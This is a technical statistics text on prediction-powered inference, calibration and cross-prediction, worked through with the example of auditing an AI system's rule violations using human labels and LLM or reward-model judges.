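Let e = f − E[Y|X] be the score's error. Replacing E[Y|X] with f changes the AIPW estimate by (1 − π) times the difference between the unlabelled and labelled averages of e. That difference has variance Var(e)(1/n + 1/N), which equals Var(e)/(n(1 − π)). Multiplying by (1 − π)² gives the variance of the change, (1 − π)Var(e)/n. The change is uncorrelated with the rest of the estimate, so its variance adds to the bound.

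Because the excess contains the variance of the error, a constant error adds nothing to it. A judge that overstates every probability by 10 points would be as useful as one that gets them all right. Van der Laan and van der Laan emphasize that ranking answers correctly isn't enough, since a score can do that and still be far from E[Y|X].

PPI does not reach the bound even with the ideal score, because it has the same variance as AIPW with every score multiplied by 1 + r, and this scaling adds error. The perfect judge with 200 labelled and 200 unlabelled answers was an extreme case of this.

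In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, Lee and Kim (2026) use "PPI" for an estimator that averages the scores over all items, so their results are about AIPW. They assume that the labelled items are a simple random sample drawn without replacement, and that the labelled fraction is known and stays strictly between 0 and 1 as the samples grow. For a judge fixed in advance, they prove that the estimator is consistent and asymptotically normal however bad the judge is. They also derive the efficiency bound for a general class of targets and show that the estimator attains it under a condition they call score calibration, which for a mean is f = E[Y|X]. They leave PPI++ for future work.

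A judge that gives only yes/no verdicts can't meet this condition unless it is perfect. Its scores are 0 and 1, so they equal the violation probabilities only if every answer is certain to be either acceptable or a violation. The optimality in the title therefore doesn't apply to the raw verdicts of judge A or judge B.

Lee and Kim also simplify the variance for a mean, but the simplification is correct only if f and Y − f are uncorrelated. This holds when f equals E[Y|X] but not for an arbitrary judge, yet they offer the resulting interval for any judge. For judge A with 200 labelled and 200 unlabelled answers, the simplified formula gives a variance of 0.00105 instead of the correct 0.00070, so the interval would be needlessly wide. Their general formula, stated just before, does not have this problem.

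### What is possible with the score alone

The bound of 0.00020 assumes that the auditor can make full use of the text. But 200 human labels are too few to learn how the chance of a violation depends on the text, which is why the auditor uses a judge. Ji and colleagues point out that a prediction, strictly speaking, adds no information, since the model computes it from data that the researcher already has. The prediction is useful because a pre-trained model has already learned patterns that the researcher could not learn from a small sample.

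They therefore consider a more restricted problem, in which text and other unstructured data enter only through the judge score. For a mean, E[Y|f] then takes the place of E[Y|X]:

Score-only bound = [π·Var(E[Y|f]) + E[Var(Y|f)]] / n

E[Y|f] is the violation rate among answers with a given score. For judge A, it is 67% for flagged answers and 5% for passed ones. The score-only bound is never lower than the full-information bound, because the score is calculated from the text and may leave out useful information.

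The excess variance of AIPW splits into two parts. One arises because reducing a whole text to one score loses information, and the other because the score may be on the wrong scale. The table shows both parts for the audit, assuming the reviewers behave as in the example above.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Full-information bound | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| Added by reducing the text to a verdict | 0.00026 | 0.00056 |
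| Score-only bound | 0.00046 | 0.00076 |
| Added by the scale of the verdict | 0.00013 | 0.00067 |
| AIPW with the raw verdict | 0.00060 | 0.00144 |

(Some sums differ in the last digit because of rounding.)

With judge B, almost half of AIPW's variance comes from the scale, which the auditor can correct without changing the judge. Reducing the variance below the score-only bound would require a better judge or more information about the answers, such as the prompt type.

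The same theory applies to a regression coefficient, with the coefficient's entry u from the previous section in place of Y. It also explains why the earlier judge that flagged every answer to a jailbreak and no others could not help estimate the difference between prompt types. When the regression formula is correct and the judge sees only the features in it, the residuals average zero at every value of the features, so the explained part of the variance is zero. *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) proves a general version of this result for independently trained models, however accurate they are. The PPI++ paper had reported improvements in generalized linear models, but these disappeared in a modified version of its simulation with independent predictions.

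### Yes/no verdicts and graded scores

For both judges in the audit, the score-only bound equals the variance that the best weight achieved earlier (0.00046 and 0.00076), so no other transformation of the verdicts could do better. The bound and the variance match because a yes/no score has only two values, so the violation rates of the flagged and passed answers always lie on a straight line. λ* is the slope of this line, converted to the PPI scale. The intercept doesn't matter, because constants cancel out of the estimate.

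Chen and colleagues state this result for yes/no human labels and yes/no judge scores. Only the judge score has to be yes/no, so the result would also hold if the reviewers rated harm from 1 to 5. However, the result applies to the best weight, and an estimated weight reaches the bound only in the limit as the number of labels grows.

With three or more possible scores, the violation rates usually don't lie on a line. Suppose that a new judge gives each answer a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and uses 0.5 for answers that mention a sensitive topic but are almost always acceptable:

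| Judge score | Share of answers | Actual violation rate | Rate on the best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 33% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 66% |

The best straight line is far too high for the middle group and too low for the top one. The squared correlation with the human labels is 0.43, the same as for judge A, so the best weight again gives a variance of 0.00046. But the score-only bound is 0.00036, which is 22% lower. No weight can reach the bound, because a weight only rescales the distances between the scores, so the middle score stays halfway between the others.

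Chen and colleagues call 1 − ρ² the fundamental limit on how much predictions can reduce the variance. For graded scores, this is true only if the violation rate is a linear function of the score. In the example, 1 − ρ² is 0.57, but with an unlimited unlabelled sample the three scores could reduce the variance to 0.44 of the labels-only value.

Ji and colleagues show that the best adjustment for a mean is E[Y|f], with the AIPW weight of 1/(1 + r). They find that earlier PPI variants, including PPI++ and the versions with a matrix of weights, reach the lowest possible variance only in special cases. In the example, the auditor would replace the scores 0, 0.5 and 1 with 0.05, 0.05 and 0.80. But the auditor does not know these three rates and would have to estimate them from the same 200 human labels, only about 40 of which are for answers with a score of 0.5.

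## Recalibrating the judge's scores with the human labels

A judge can rank answers well even when the distances between its scores don't match the differences in risk. Suppose the auditor tries a new judge that scores every answer 1, 2 or 3, and each score is equally common. Reviewers would find violations in 5% of the answers scored 1, 5% of those scored 2 and 65% of those scored 3, so the overall violation rate is 25%. The order is right because a higher score never means a lower risk, but the risk stays the same from 1 to 2 and rises by 60 percentage points from 2 to 3, even though the scores are equally spaced.

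Chen and colleagues point out that the PPI estimate stays unbiased if the auditor replaces every score f with g(f), for any function g chosen in advance. Power tuning searches only among the functions λf, while calibration searches a wider family for the function whose values come closest to the human labels. The ideal function is E[Y|f], which takes the values 0.05, 0.05 and 0.65 here and reaches the score-only bound.

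In this example, Var(Y) is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, Cov(Y, f) is 0.2 and Var(f) is 2/3. With an unlimited unlabelled sample:

- The best weight removes Cov(Y, f)²/Var(f) = 0.04/(2/3) = 0.06 from Var(Y), a reduction of 32%.
- The ideal calibration removes the variance of the three rates around 25%, which is (0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4²)/3 = 0.08, a reduction of 43%.

| Version of the scores | Values for scores 1, 2 and 3 | Variance compared with labels only | Human labels needed to match 200 labels plus the judge |
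|---|---|---|---|
| Raw (PPI) | 1, 2, 3 | +142% | 83 |
| Best weight | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | −32% | 294 |
| Ideal calibration | 0.05, 0.05, 0.65 | −43% | 349 |

Calibration is therefore worth up to 55 more reviews than the best weight, depending on how well the auditor can estimate the three rates.

### Linear calibration

The simplest calibration uses a straight line. Van der Laan and van der Laan give this algorithm:

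1. In the labelled sample, fit the least-squares line that predicts the human label from the judge score. Call its slope a and its intercept b.
2. Replace every score f in both samples with the calibrated score c = af + b.
3. Average c over all n + N items. This is the estimate.
4. Compute the standard error as the square root of Var(Y − (1 − π)c)/n + (1 − π)²Var(c)/N. The first variance comes from the labelled sample and the second from the unlabelled sample.
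5. Form the interval from the standard error as before.

Unlike every earlier estimate, step 3 needs no term for the judge's average error, because fitting a least-squares line with an intercept makes the calibrated scores' errors average exactly zero in the labelled sample. The estimate is therefore AIPW with calibrated scores.

In the audit outcome used earlier, judge A flagged 49 of the 200 labelled answers, and 34 of those were violations. Of the 151 answers it passed, 9 were violations. The fitted line assigns 34/49 = 0.694 to each flagged answer and 9/151 = 0.060 to each passed answer. Judge A flagged 2,459 of all 10,200 answers, so the estimate is (2,459 × 0.694 + 7,741 × 0.060)/10,200 = 21.25%.

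Power tuning also gave 21.25% before rounding to one decimal, and the agreement is no accident. The least-squares intercept is the average human label minus a times the average labelled score. Substituting this into step 3 gives

Linear calibration estimate = labels-only estimate + a(1 − π) × (average of f over the unlabelled items − average of f over the labelled items)

This is the weighted estimate with λ = a(1 − π), or a/(1 + r). The PPI++ weight has the same covariance in its numerator but divides by the variance of all the scores, while the least-squares slope divides by the variance of the labelled scores alone. Both weights converge to λ*. The two estimates differ by the gap between the weights multiplied by the bracket. Like the effect of a slightly mistuned weight, this difference shrinks faster than the standard error, so the two estimators are called equivalent to first order.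 In the audit outcome, the difference is 0.003 percentage points.

Van der Laan and van der Laan prove the equivalence for random samples with finite variances, provided the software does not clip the weight. Linear calibration therefore has the same large-sample guarantee and the same limit as unclipped PPI++. In the example with three scores, the best line assigns rates of −5%, 25% and 55%, and the reduction in variance stays at 32%. The negative rate does no harm because the line's errors still average zero.

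The line is also more practical than a weight, because the auditor can fit it with ordinary regression software and add other known features of an answer, such as the prompt type, to the regression.

### Isotonic calibration

Isotonic calibration replaces the straight line with any function that never falls as the score rises. Among all such functions, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the human labels. The standard algorithm, called pool-adjacent-violators, has nothing to tune:

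1. Sort the labelled answers by score and compute the violation rate at each distinct score.
2. Wherever a rate is higher than the next one up, merge the two groups and give both their combined rate.
3. Repeat until no rate is higher than the next.
4. Replace every score in both samples with the fitted rate. For a score between two labelled scores, interpolate. For a score outside their range, use the nearest fitted rate.
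5. Average the calibrated scores over all n + N items, and compute the interval as for linear calibration.

Suppose that the auditor's 200 reviews of the new judge's answers turn out as follows:

| Judge score | Labelled answers | Violations | Observed rate | Isotonic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 4 | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 66 | 3 | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 70 | 46 | 65.7% | 65.7% |

The first two rates are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them into 7/130 = 5.4%. The labels-only estimate is 53/200 = 26.5%, but the labelled sample contains slightly too many answers with a score of 3. If each score accounts for exactly a third of all 10,200 answers, the isotonic estimate is (2 × 5.4% + 65.7%)/3 = 25.5%. Its standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 3.1 for the labels-only estimate.

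Each group's fitted rate is the average human label in that group, so the errors again average to zero and the estimate needs no separate correction. With a yes/no judge, there are only two groups. If the flagged answers have the higher violation rate, linear and isotonic calibration give identical results.

Isotonic calibration can't use information that contradicts the order of the scores. Suppose that the middle score had the 65% rate and the other two had 5%, perhaps because the judge gives a 3 to answers that quote a dangerous request while refusing it. Replacing each score with its average label would reduce the variance by 43%. Isotonic calibration would merge the top two groups at 35% and reduce the variance by only 11%, and a straight line would have a slope of zero and not reduce it at all. If the scores ran entirely backwards, isotonic calibration would merge all of them into one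 group and return the labels-only estimate. The auditor can avoid this by reversing the sign of the scores first. An unclipped line doesn't need this step because its slope can be negative.

### What the isotonic guarantee covers

Let g₀ be the nondecreasing function that fits best over the whole pool. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that, as n grows, the isotonic estimate approaches a bell curve centred on θ with

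Variance = [Var(Y) − (1 − π)Var(g₀(f))] / n

The subtracted term can't be negative, so the estimate's asymptotic variance is no larger than it would be with the human labels alone. By the same measure, the estimate is no worse than AIPW with any other nondecreasing function of the score. That includes AIPW with the raw scores, PPI, PPI++ with a non-negative weight and linear calibration with a non-negative slope. If the violation rate never falls as the score rises, then g₀(f) is E[Y|f], and no transformation of the score, monotone or not, has a smaller asymptotic variance. The word "calibeating" in the paper's title comes from Foster and Hart's work on forecasting, and here it means improving on a score by recalibrating it.

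The proof requires the same random sampling and fixed judge as the PPI++ guarantee, and a labelled fraction that approaches a limit below 1. The average human label at a given score must also be bounded, the fitted function must stay bounded as n grows, and the labels must not have heavy tails around their average. Yes/no labels always meet these last three conditions. The violation rate doesn't have to be a smooth function of the score, and the auditor doesn't have to split the labelled sample.

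The guarantee is asymptotic, and convergence may be slow. The proof bounds the error from fitting the function at order n^(−2/3), while the standard error is of order n^(−1/2). The ratio of this bound to the standard error falls as n^(−1/6), so halving the ratio takes 64 times as many labels. With a single estimated weight, halving the corresponding ratio takes only four times as many. The proof gives no constants, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether 200 labels are enough.

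### Recalibration with more than the score

The auditor often knows something about an answer besides its score, such as the type of prompt. If each judge's error rates are the same on jailbreaks as on ordinary prompts, an answer flagged by judge A has a 77% chance of being a violation when the prompt is a jailbreak, but only 47% when it is ordinary. With an unlimited unlabelled sample, an auditor who knew the violation rate for every combination of verdict and prompt type could reduce the variance by 47% with judge A, compared with 43% using the verdict alone. With judge B, the reduction would be 11% instead of 5%. The prompt type alone would reduce the variance by 6%, slightly more than judge B's verdict alone.

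Recalibrated PPI, the method that Ji and colleagues propose, learns such combinations with flexible machine learning, such as a random forest. For a mean, it works as follows:

1. Split the labelled sample at random into three folds.
2. On one fold, train a model to predict the human label from the judge score and the other known features.
3. On another fold, compute the best weight for the model's predictions, as in power tuning.
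4. Compute the weighted estimate from the labels in that same fold and the whole unlabelled sample.
5. Rotate the folds so that each one supplies the estimate once, and average the three estimates.

The remaining fold supplies a first estimate of the target. A regression needs this estimate because the model has to predict each item's gradient at the target, but a mean doesn't. With several coefficients, a full matrix replaces the weight. Ji and colleagues make the added loss linear in the coefficients, so the minimization stays convex whenever the original loss is, whatever model they train in step 2.

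Separate folds are needed because a flexible model can memorize the labels it is trained on, which would make the correction too small. The weight protects against a model that predicts poorly. If the model's predictions converge to any fixed function as n grows, even a wrong one, the estimate's asymptotic variance is no larger than that of the estimate from labels only. If the predictions converge to the true average label given the score and the features, the estimate has the smallest asymptotic variance possible with that information.

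If the recalibration model converges to the wrong function, the estimator could do worse than PPI++ with the raw score, because the guarantee only compares it with using the labels alone. As in the PPI++ paper, the abstract's "always improves" also overstates a guarantee that is only asymptotic.

In *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning*, Xu, Witten and Shojaie use a separate estimator for each of these two goals. Their safe estimator regresses the human labels on a fixed list of functions of what the auditor knows, such as the score, its square and the prompt type. For each function, it then multiplies the fitted coefficient by the function's average over all items minus its average over the labelled items, and adds these products to the labels-only estimate.

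With the score as the only function, the estimator is unclipped PPI++. With the score and its square, it can fit any three rates, because a parabola passes through any three points, so it would reach the full 43% reduction for the judge with three scores. Even with a poor list of functions, the estimator is asymptotically no worse than the labels-only estimate it starts from, as long as the functions have finite variances and none duplicates the others.

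The efficient estimator lets the list grow with n, for instance by adding polynomial terms, so that the fit can approach E[Y|X]. The list must grow slowly enough for the labels to determine the coefficients. To prove that the estimator reaches the efficiency bound, Xu and colleagues also assume that E[Y|X] is smooth, with more well-behaved derivatives than X has entries. Two such derivatives are enough if X is just a judge score, but if X is a thousand numbers that describe the text of an answer, the assumption requires more than a thousand, which nobody could check. So in practice the efficient estimator also relies on a judge to condense the text into a few numbers. Ji and colleagues report that the growing list can be numerically unstable, though they are comparing it with their own method.

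### Tests with reward models as judges

Van der Laan and van der Laan tested calibration on PPE, a public benchmark for reward models, which are models that score the answers of other language models. In the human-preference part, the target is the share of comparisons in which people prefer a given model's answer, with ties counting as half. In the correctness part, each item is a pair of answers from the same model to a question on mathematics, science, coding or another subject. One answer is correct, and the target is how often it is the first. The researchers split the data into labelled and unlabelled samples 200 times and averaged the results over models and judges. The mean squared errors with 100 human labels were:

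| Method | Human preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.001425 | 0.002010 |
| PPI, raw scores | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| AIPW, raw scores | 0.440 | 0.353 |
| Linear calibration | 0.001391 | 0.001813 |

On human preference, PPI has a mean squared error of 0.495, about 350 times that of the human labels alone. Its estimate is typically off by 70 percentage points, compared with less than 4 points for the labels alone. An error of that size is too large for the estimate to be of any use, since the share has to lie between 0 and 100%.

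The scale of the scores explains the failure. The human labels lie between 0 and 1, but a reward model's scores can have any scale, because its developers only need better answers to score higher. PPI gives these scores a weight of 1, so it treats a one-unit difference in score as 100 percentage points. An error of 0.495 with 100 labels is roughly what scores with a standard deviation of 7 would produce.

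Not every judge failed like this. The largest losses came from the reward models Skywork and Athene, while with another, ArmoRM, all the main methods had similar errors. The ratio of the labels-only error to PPI's error, computed separately for each judge and model and then averaged, was 0.30 on human preference. If every judge had failed by a factor of 350, the average would have been about 0.003. The errors in the table therefore reflect the worst judges rather than a typical one.

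Linear calibration removes the problem but lowers the error only slightly compared with using labels alone, by 2.4% on human preference and 9.8% on correctness. Rescaling a score can't add information to it, so ρ² still limits the gain. Gains of this size suggest correlations of about 0.2 on human preference, which would make the average reward model about as informative there as judge B, and a little over 0.3 on correctness. With 400 labels, the reductions were 2.6% and 10.5%, so more labels for fitting the line hardly helped. The labels themselves may also limit the gain, since people often disagree about which of two answers is better.

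Nearly all of the repair came from the scale, so power tuning achieved most of it too. On correctness with 100 labels, the methods reduced the variance relative to labels only by the following amounts, with any negative reduction counted as zero:

- 7.0% for PPI++ with a clipped weight
- 9.5% for an unclipped weight
- 10.1% for linear calibration
- 8.9% for isotonic calibration

The researchers also ranked eight models by their estimated win rates. With 100 labels, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.46 for PPI and 0.85 for both linear calibration and the human labels alone. With 400 labels, linear calibration identified the best model in 64.6% of the splits, and the human labels alone did so in 62.5%. An auditor who wanted only a ranking could have ignored the reward models and done almost as well.

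With 100 labels, linear calibration's nominal 90% intervals covered the true value in 91% of splits on human preference and 93% on correctness. With 400 labels, coverage on correctness rose to 99% for both these intervals and the labels-only ones. The true value is the average of a fixed dataset, so intervals designed for a larger population are too wide when the labelled sample is a large part of the data.

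In a separate check on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, ArmoRM's score ranked answers well but had the wrong scale. The share of correct answers rose from 8% in the lowest of twelve score ranges to 92% in the highest. Yet the raw scores, taken as probabilities, had a mean squared prediction error of 0.468, worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% every time. Platt scaling uses logistic regression to fit an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Fitted on 100 labels, it reduced the error on the remaining answers to 0.202.

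### Calibration with few labels

A more flexible calibration requires more estimates. If the auditor replaces each of k equally common scores with the average label at that score, estimating these averages multiplies the remaining variance by about 1 + (k − 1)/n, by a standard approximation from survey statistics. For the judge with three scores, this lowers the gain from 43% to 42% with 200 labels and to 37% with 20, which is still more than the best weight gives. The added variance grows quickly with the number of groups, and a judge that outputs probabilities may give every answer a different score. In that case, isotonic calibration has to use the labels to choose its groups.

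Van der Laan and van der Laan compared linear and isotonic calibration on the three ppi_py datasets they also used to test clipping. With 50 labels, linear calibration had a lower variance on all three. Isotonic calibration had a slightly lower variance on two of them with the largest labelled samples, of 500 or 1,000 items. They had already limited isotonic calibration's flexibility by putting at least 10 labelled items in each group.

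Fitting the calibration harms the intervals more than the estimates, as fitting a weight does. If the three highest-scoring answers in a labelled sample of 20 are all violations, isotonic calibration gives high scores a violation rate of 100%. The fitted errors for those answers are then zero, which makes the standard error too small. In a simulation with yes/no labels and 16 unlabelled items for each labelled one, nominal 95% isotonic intervals covered the true value only 81% to 87% of the time at n = 20, depending on how far off the scores were. In another simulation with a badly scaled score, coverage was still only 91% to 93% at n = 400 for linear, isotonic and smooth monotone calibration.

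Leave-one-out calibration stops a label from influencing its own calibrated score:

1. For each labelled item, fit the calibration function on the other n − 1 labelled items.
2. Apply this function to all the unlabelled items and average the results. Subtract the item's own calibrated score.
3. Multiply the difference by 1 − π and add the item's human label.
4. Average the results over the n labelled items.

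Like an estimate with a cross-fitted weight, this estimate is exactly unbiased at any sample size. It still needs the correction term, because errors on left-out items need not average zero. The standard error also uses these errors, which are larger than they would be if the items were included in the fit. If a group has k labels and the calibration function is the group's average, leaving an item out multiplies its error by k/(k − 1), so each error in a group of seven grows by a sixth.

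At n = 20, leave-one-out fitting raised the coverage of the isotonic intervals to between 90.5% and 92.5%, still short of 95%. It also widened the intervals and increased the errors of the estimates. Across 14 combinations of sample size and score quality, leave-one-out fitting reduced the isotonic error in only one. For linear calibration, it reduced the error by at most 2%.

Recalibrated PPI is most at risk when labels are few, because each step uses only a third of them. Van der Laan and van der Laan ran it with a small neural network in the same 14 settings. With 50 or more labels, its root-mean-square error was 33% to 42% lower than that of the labels-only estimate. With 20 labels, its error was 1.5 times the labels-only error when the scores were slightly off and 9.7 times when they were badly off. In the worst case, the network gave almost every item the same prediction. The variance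 of the predictions, which is in the denominator of the weight, was therefore so small that the weight reached 1,238.

The weight is meant to make recalibrated PPI safe, but with about seven labels per fold it caused the largest error. Neither the neural network nor a random forest beat smooth monotone calibration in any setting. The comparison favours the simpler methods because the simulated judge gave only a single score, and the violation rate always rose with that score. Ji and colleagues designed their method for problems with other informative features, and they suggest using more than three folds when the model needs more training labels.

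## Cross-prediction when the judge is trained on the labelled data

PPI is unbiased only if the auditor finalizes the judge before using the labelled sample. Existing judges may handle an unusual rule badly. The auditor then has to fine-tune one or develop a new grading prompt, but the only examples available are the 200 reviews that are also needed to correct the judge. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) use every review for both training and correction. They train several judges on overlapping parts of the labelled sample and correct each judge only with labels it did not train on.

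### Training and correcting on the same labels

Suppose the judge is a lookup table that repeats the reviewers' verdict on each of the 200 reviewed answers and passes every other answer. It makes no errors on the labelled sample, so PPI corrects nothing. It also flags none of the 10,000 unlabelled answers, so the PPI estimate is 0%, with an interval of zero width.

A more realistic judge copies the reviewers' verdict on the most similar reviewed answer. It too makes no errors on the labelled sample, because each reviewed answer is most similar to itself. If similarity in wording is unrelated to breaking the rule, the judge flags new answers at roughly the rate at which reviewers found violations. The PPI estimate is then at best as precise as the labels-only estimate, which has a standard error of 2.8 points. The usual formula gives a variance of only Var(f)/N = 0.16/10,000, or a standard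 error of 0.4 points. A nominal 95% interval based on this formula would contain the true rate in at most about 22% of audits.

This problem is called label leakage, or "double dipping" in Lee and Kim's paper. The judge learns random noise in the labels along with any real pattern, so the noise cancels out of the measured errors.

Choosing a prompt or a decision threshold by its agreement with the human labels is a form of training, so it can cause leakage even if no model parameter changes. Suppose an engineer tries 20 prompts that all have judge A's error rates but make their mistakes independently. Each prompt disagrees with the reviewers on 12% of answers in the pool, but the prompt that best matches the 200 labels will disagree on only about 8% of the labelled answers. The average correction shrinks in proportion, from −4.0 to −2.6 points, so PPI overestimates the violation rate by about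 1.4 points. The coverage of a nominal 95% interval falls to about 90%. In practice, prompts for the same model tend to share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

The same goes for few-shot examples, which are worked examples included in the prompt. If the prompt contains ten reviewed answers with the reviewers' verdicts, the judge can copy those verdicts, so the auditor should leave these answers out of the correction.

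Leakage does more harm when the training procedure can follow individual labels more closely. Lee and Kim note that reusing the labels is generally harmless in large samples if the trained judge comes close to E[Y|X] and belongs to a sufficiently simple family of functions. A fine-tuned neural network usually needs separate folds, but a fitted weight or an isotonic curve is simple enough for its large-sample guarantee to hold without them.

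### Data splitting

The easiest way to prevent leakage is to train the judge on some of the labels and correct it with the rest. The trained judge does not depend on the remaining labels, so it can be treated as fixed and all the earlier results apply, where n is now the number of remaining labels.

This wastes labels. Suppose that training on 100 of the 200 reviews produces a judge with judge A's error rates. The PPI estimate then has variance 0.1184/100 + 0.000018 = 0.0012, 50% higher than the labels-only variance of 0.0008. With an even split, PPI beats the labels-only estimate only if Var(Y − f) is less than half of Var(Y). Training on 20 reviews would leave 180 for the correction, but would probably produce a worse judge.

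Power tuning doesn't recover the precision lost by using some of the labels to train the judge. Its guarantee is relative to the average of the labels left for the correction, which is less precise than the average of all 200. The result is also partly arbitrary, because another random split of the same reviews would produce a different judge and a different estimate.

### The K-fold algorithm

Cross-prediction trains K judges instead of one. With K = 10, the audit would proceed as follows.

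1. Divide the 200 labelled answers at random into ten folds of 20.
2. For each fold, train a judge on the 180 labelled answers outside it.
3. Use each judge to score the 20 answers in the fold that it did not train on.
4. Use all ten judges to score every unlabelled answer, and average the ten scores.
5. Add the average score of the unlabelled answers to the average of Y − f over the 200 labelled answers, where each f comes from step 3.

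Write f₁, …, f_K for the judges. The estimator is

Cross-prediction estimate = (average of (f₁ + … + f_K)/K over the N unlabelled items) + (average of Y − f_j over the n labelled items, where j is the item's own fold)

The judges can be any kind of model, such as random forests or neural networks, and the auditor can train them from scratch or fine-tune an existing model. According to Zrnic and Candès, the estimate with linear models is the same as one that Zhang and Bradic published in 2022.

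The estimate of a mean has no bias at any sample size. The proof considers one fold at a time:

- Judge j is independent of the answers in fold j and of the unlabelled answers, and both are random draws from the same pool. Its average score therefore has the same expectation in both places. Call it a.
- The average of Y − f_j over fold j has expectation θ − a.
- Adding judge j's average score over the unlabelled answers gives (θ − a) + a = θ.
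- The cross-prediction estimate is the average of K such sums, so its expectation is also θ.

The proof holds even if the training doesn't produce a useful judge. If the training procedure produces lookup tables, each judge passes all the unlabelled answers and all the answers in its own fold, so every f in the formula is zero and the result is the labels-only estimate.

Cross-prediction requires that the labels in a fold have no influence on that fold's judge. If an engineer selects a prompt by its agreement with the labels, they must repeat the selection for each fold, using only the other nine. Software can do this, but an engineer who has read all 200 reviews can't keep the 20 in the held-out fold from influencing the next prompt they write. Data splitting is therefore more practical for handwritten prompts.

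Step 4 requires 100,000 scores instead of 10,000. Lee and Kim allow a version that needs fewer scores, in which a single judge trained on all the labels scores the unlabelled answers. This judge differs from the judges whose scores are corrected using the labelled sample, so the average scores no longer cancel exactly, and the estimate can be slightly biased at a given n.

### The stability assumption

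The estimate is unbiased, but constructing a confidence interval for it is difficult because the judges' training sets overlap. Each label helps train nine judges and correct the tenth, so the terms in the estimate are not independent and the ordinary central limit theorem doesn't apply.

Zrnic and Candès deal with this by assuming that the judges are stable. Imagine training a judge on every possible sample of n − n/K labelled items and averaging the resulting scores for each answer. Call this average judge f̄. The assumption is that

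√(K × Var(f₁ − f̄)) shrinks to zero on average as n grows

where the variance is over new answers, with the judge f₁ held fixed. In other words, the judges must all converge to the same function, apart from constant offsets, which cancel out of the estimate. With a fixed number of folds, any speed of convergence is enough. The average judge can be badly wrong.

The assumption rules out training procedures whose output still depends on a few labels no matter how many there are. The judge that copies the verdict on the most similar reviewed answer violates it if reviewers sometimes disagree about near-identical answers, since its verdict depends on which one is closest. Prompt selection violates it if two prompts with different mistakes agree equally often with the reviewers, because chance decides between them at any n. If one candidate is better than all the others, selection settles on it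 as n grows and is stable. Leave-one-out training, with K = n, requires Var(f₁ − f̄) to shrink faster than 1/n.

An auditor can compare the K judges' scores on the unlabelled answers, but agreement between them is weak evidence of stability. With ten folds, any two judges share 160 of their 180 training labels, so they are likely to be more alike than judges trained on separate samples. Zrnic and Candès concede that stability is hard to verify for complex models, and rely on experiments to show that their intervals work.

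If the judges are stable, n/N approaches a limit, and the variances below approach non-zero limits, the distribution of the estimate approaches a bell curve centred on θ with

Variance = Var(Y − f̄)/n + Var(f̄)/N

This is the PPI variance for a fixed judge f̄. Replacing each f_j in the estimate with f̄ changes fold j's contribution by the difference between two averages of f_j − f̄, one over the unlabelled answers and one over the fold. Given judge j, both averages have the same expectation, so the change is zero on average, and its variance is proportional to Var(f_j − f̄). As Var(f_j − f̄) goes to zero, the change becomes negligible compared with the standard error, so the ordinary theorem for PPI with one fixed judge applies.

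Zrnic and Candès prove the same result for quantiles and regression coefficients, with gradients of the loss in place of the scores.

### Estimating the variance

The auditor doesn't have the average judge, so Zrnic and Candès approximate it by bootstrapping the training:

1. Draw n − n/K labelled items at random and train a judge on them. Repeat this B times.
2. Average the B judges' scores for each unlabelled item. The variance of these averages estimates Var(f̄).
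3. Compute each judge's errors, Y − f, on the labelled items left out of its training draw. The variance of all these errors together estimates Var(Y − f̄).
4. Put both estimates into the variance formula.

Step 3 uses the errors of individual judges because an average over all B judges would include some that had trained on the item. Individual judges' errors usually vary more than those of their average, so this step tends to make the interval a little wider than the formula requires.

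In their simulations, Zrnic and Candès used ten folds and B = 30, which takes 40 training runs per estimate. This is easy with decision trees but takes a lot of compute with a fine-tuned language model. A bootstrap version by Zrnic trains only the K original judges. It scores all items as in cross-prediction, then resamples the scored items. On galaxy images and census data, this version had more power than the bootstrap with data splitting.

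Lee and Kim also offer a method that trains one judge, once, on all the labels, uses the same labels for the correction, and then adjusts the variance for the leakage. The judge has to be a kernel ridge regression, a smooth curve-fitting method in which each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. This makes it possible to calculate an effective number of fitted parameters. As in ordinary regression, dividing the sum of squared errors by n minus this number, rather than by n, makes up for errors that are too small. If a judge reproduced every label exactly, the effective number would be n and the calculation would give zero divided by zero. Lee and Kim prove that their interval is valid in large samples for a mean, but they point out that other types of judge would need their own adjustments.

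### Experiments with deforestation, galaxies and incomes

Zrnic and Candès compared cross-prediction with the labels-only method and with PPI after data splitting. Their main example was estimating the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015. They had trusted labels for 3,192 locations. In each of 100 trials, they randomly chose 319, 638 or 957 of these as the labelled sample and treated the rest as unlabelled. They used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, to adapt an existing satellite-based predictor to the labels. Cross-prediction used ten folds, while data splitting used 10% of the labels for training. The target coverage was 90%.

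Cross-prediction had the narrowest intervals at all three sample sizes and maintained the target coverage. Its intervals also varied less from trial to trial, as they did on two other datasets. The table gives the standard deviations of the interval's lower and upper ends at each dataset's smallest n.

| Dataset | Human labels (n) | Cross-prediction | PPI with data splitting | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
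| Deforestation (percentage points) | 319 | 1.58 and 1.82 | 2.00 and 2.40 | 1.95 and 2.32 |
| Spiral galaxies (percentage points) | 10,000 | 0.29 and 0.29 | 0.36 and 0.37 | 0.37 and 0.38 |
| Income regression (units of the coefficient) | about 37,800 | 11.3 and 12.2 | 13.1 and 13.9 | 14.5 and 15.6 |

For deforestation, cross-prediction reduced these standard deviations by 19% and 22% compared with using labels only. Matching those reductions with human labels alone would take roughly 50% to 60% more labels.

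For the galaxies, the researchers fine-tuned an image-recognition network on 10,000 to 30,000 of 167,434 annotated images, using three folds. Both prediction-based methods gave narrower intervals than the labels-only method, and cross-prediction gave the narrowest.

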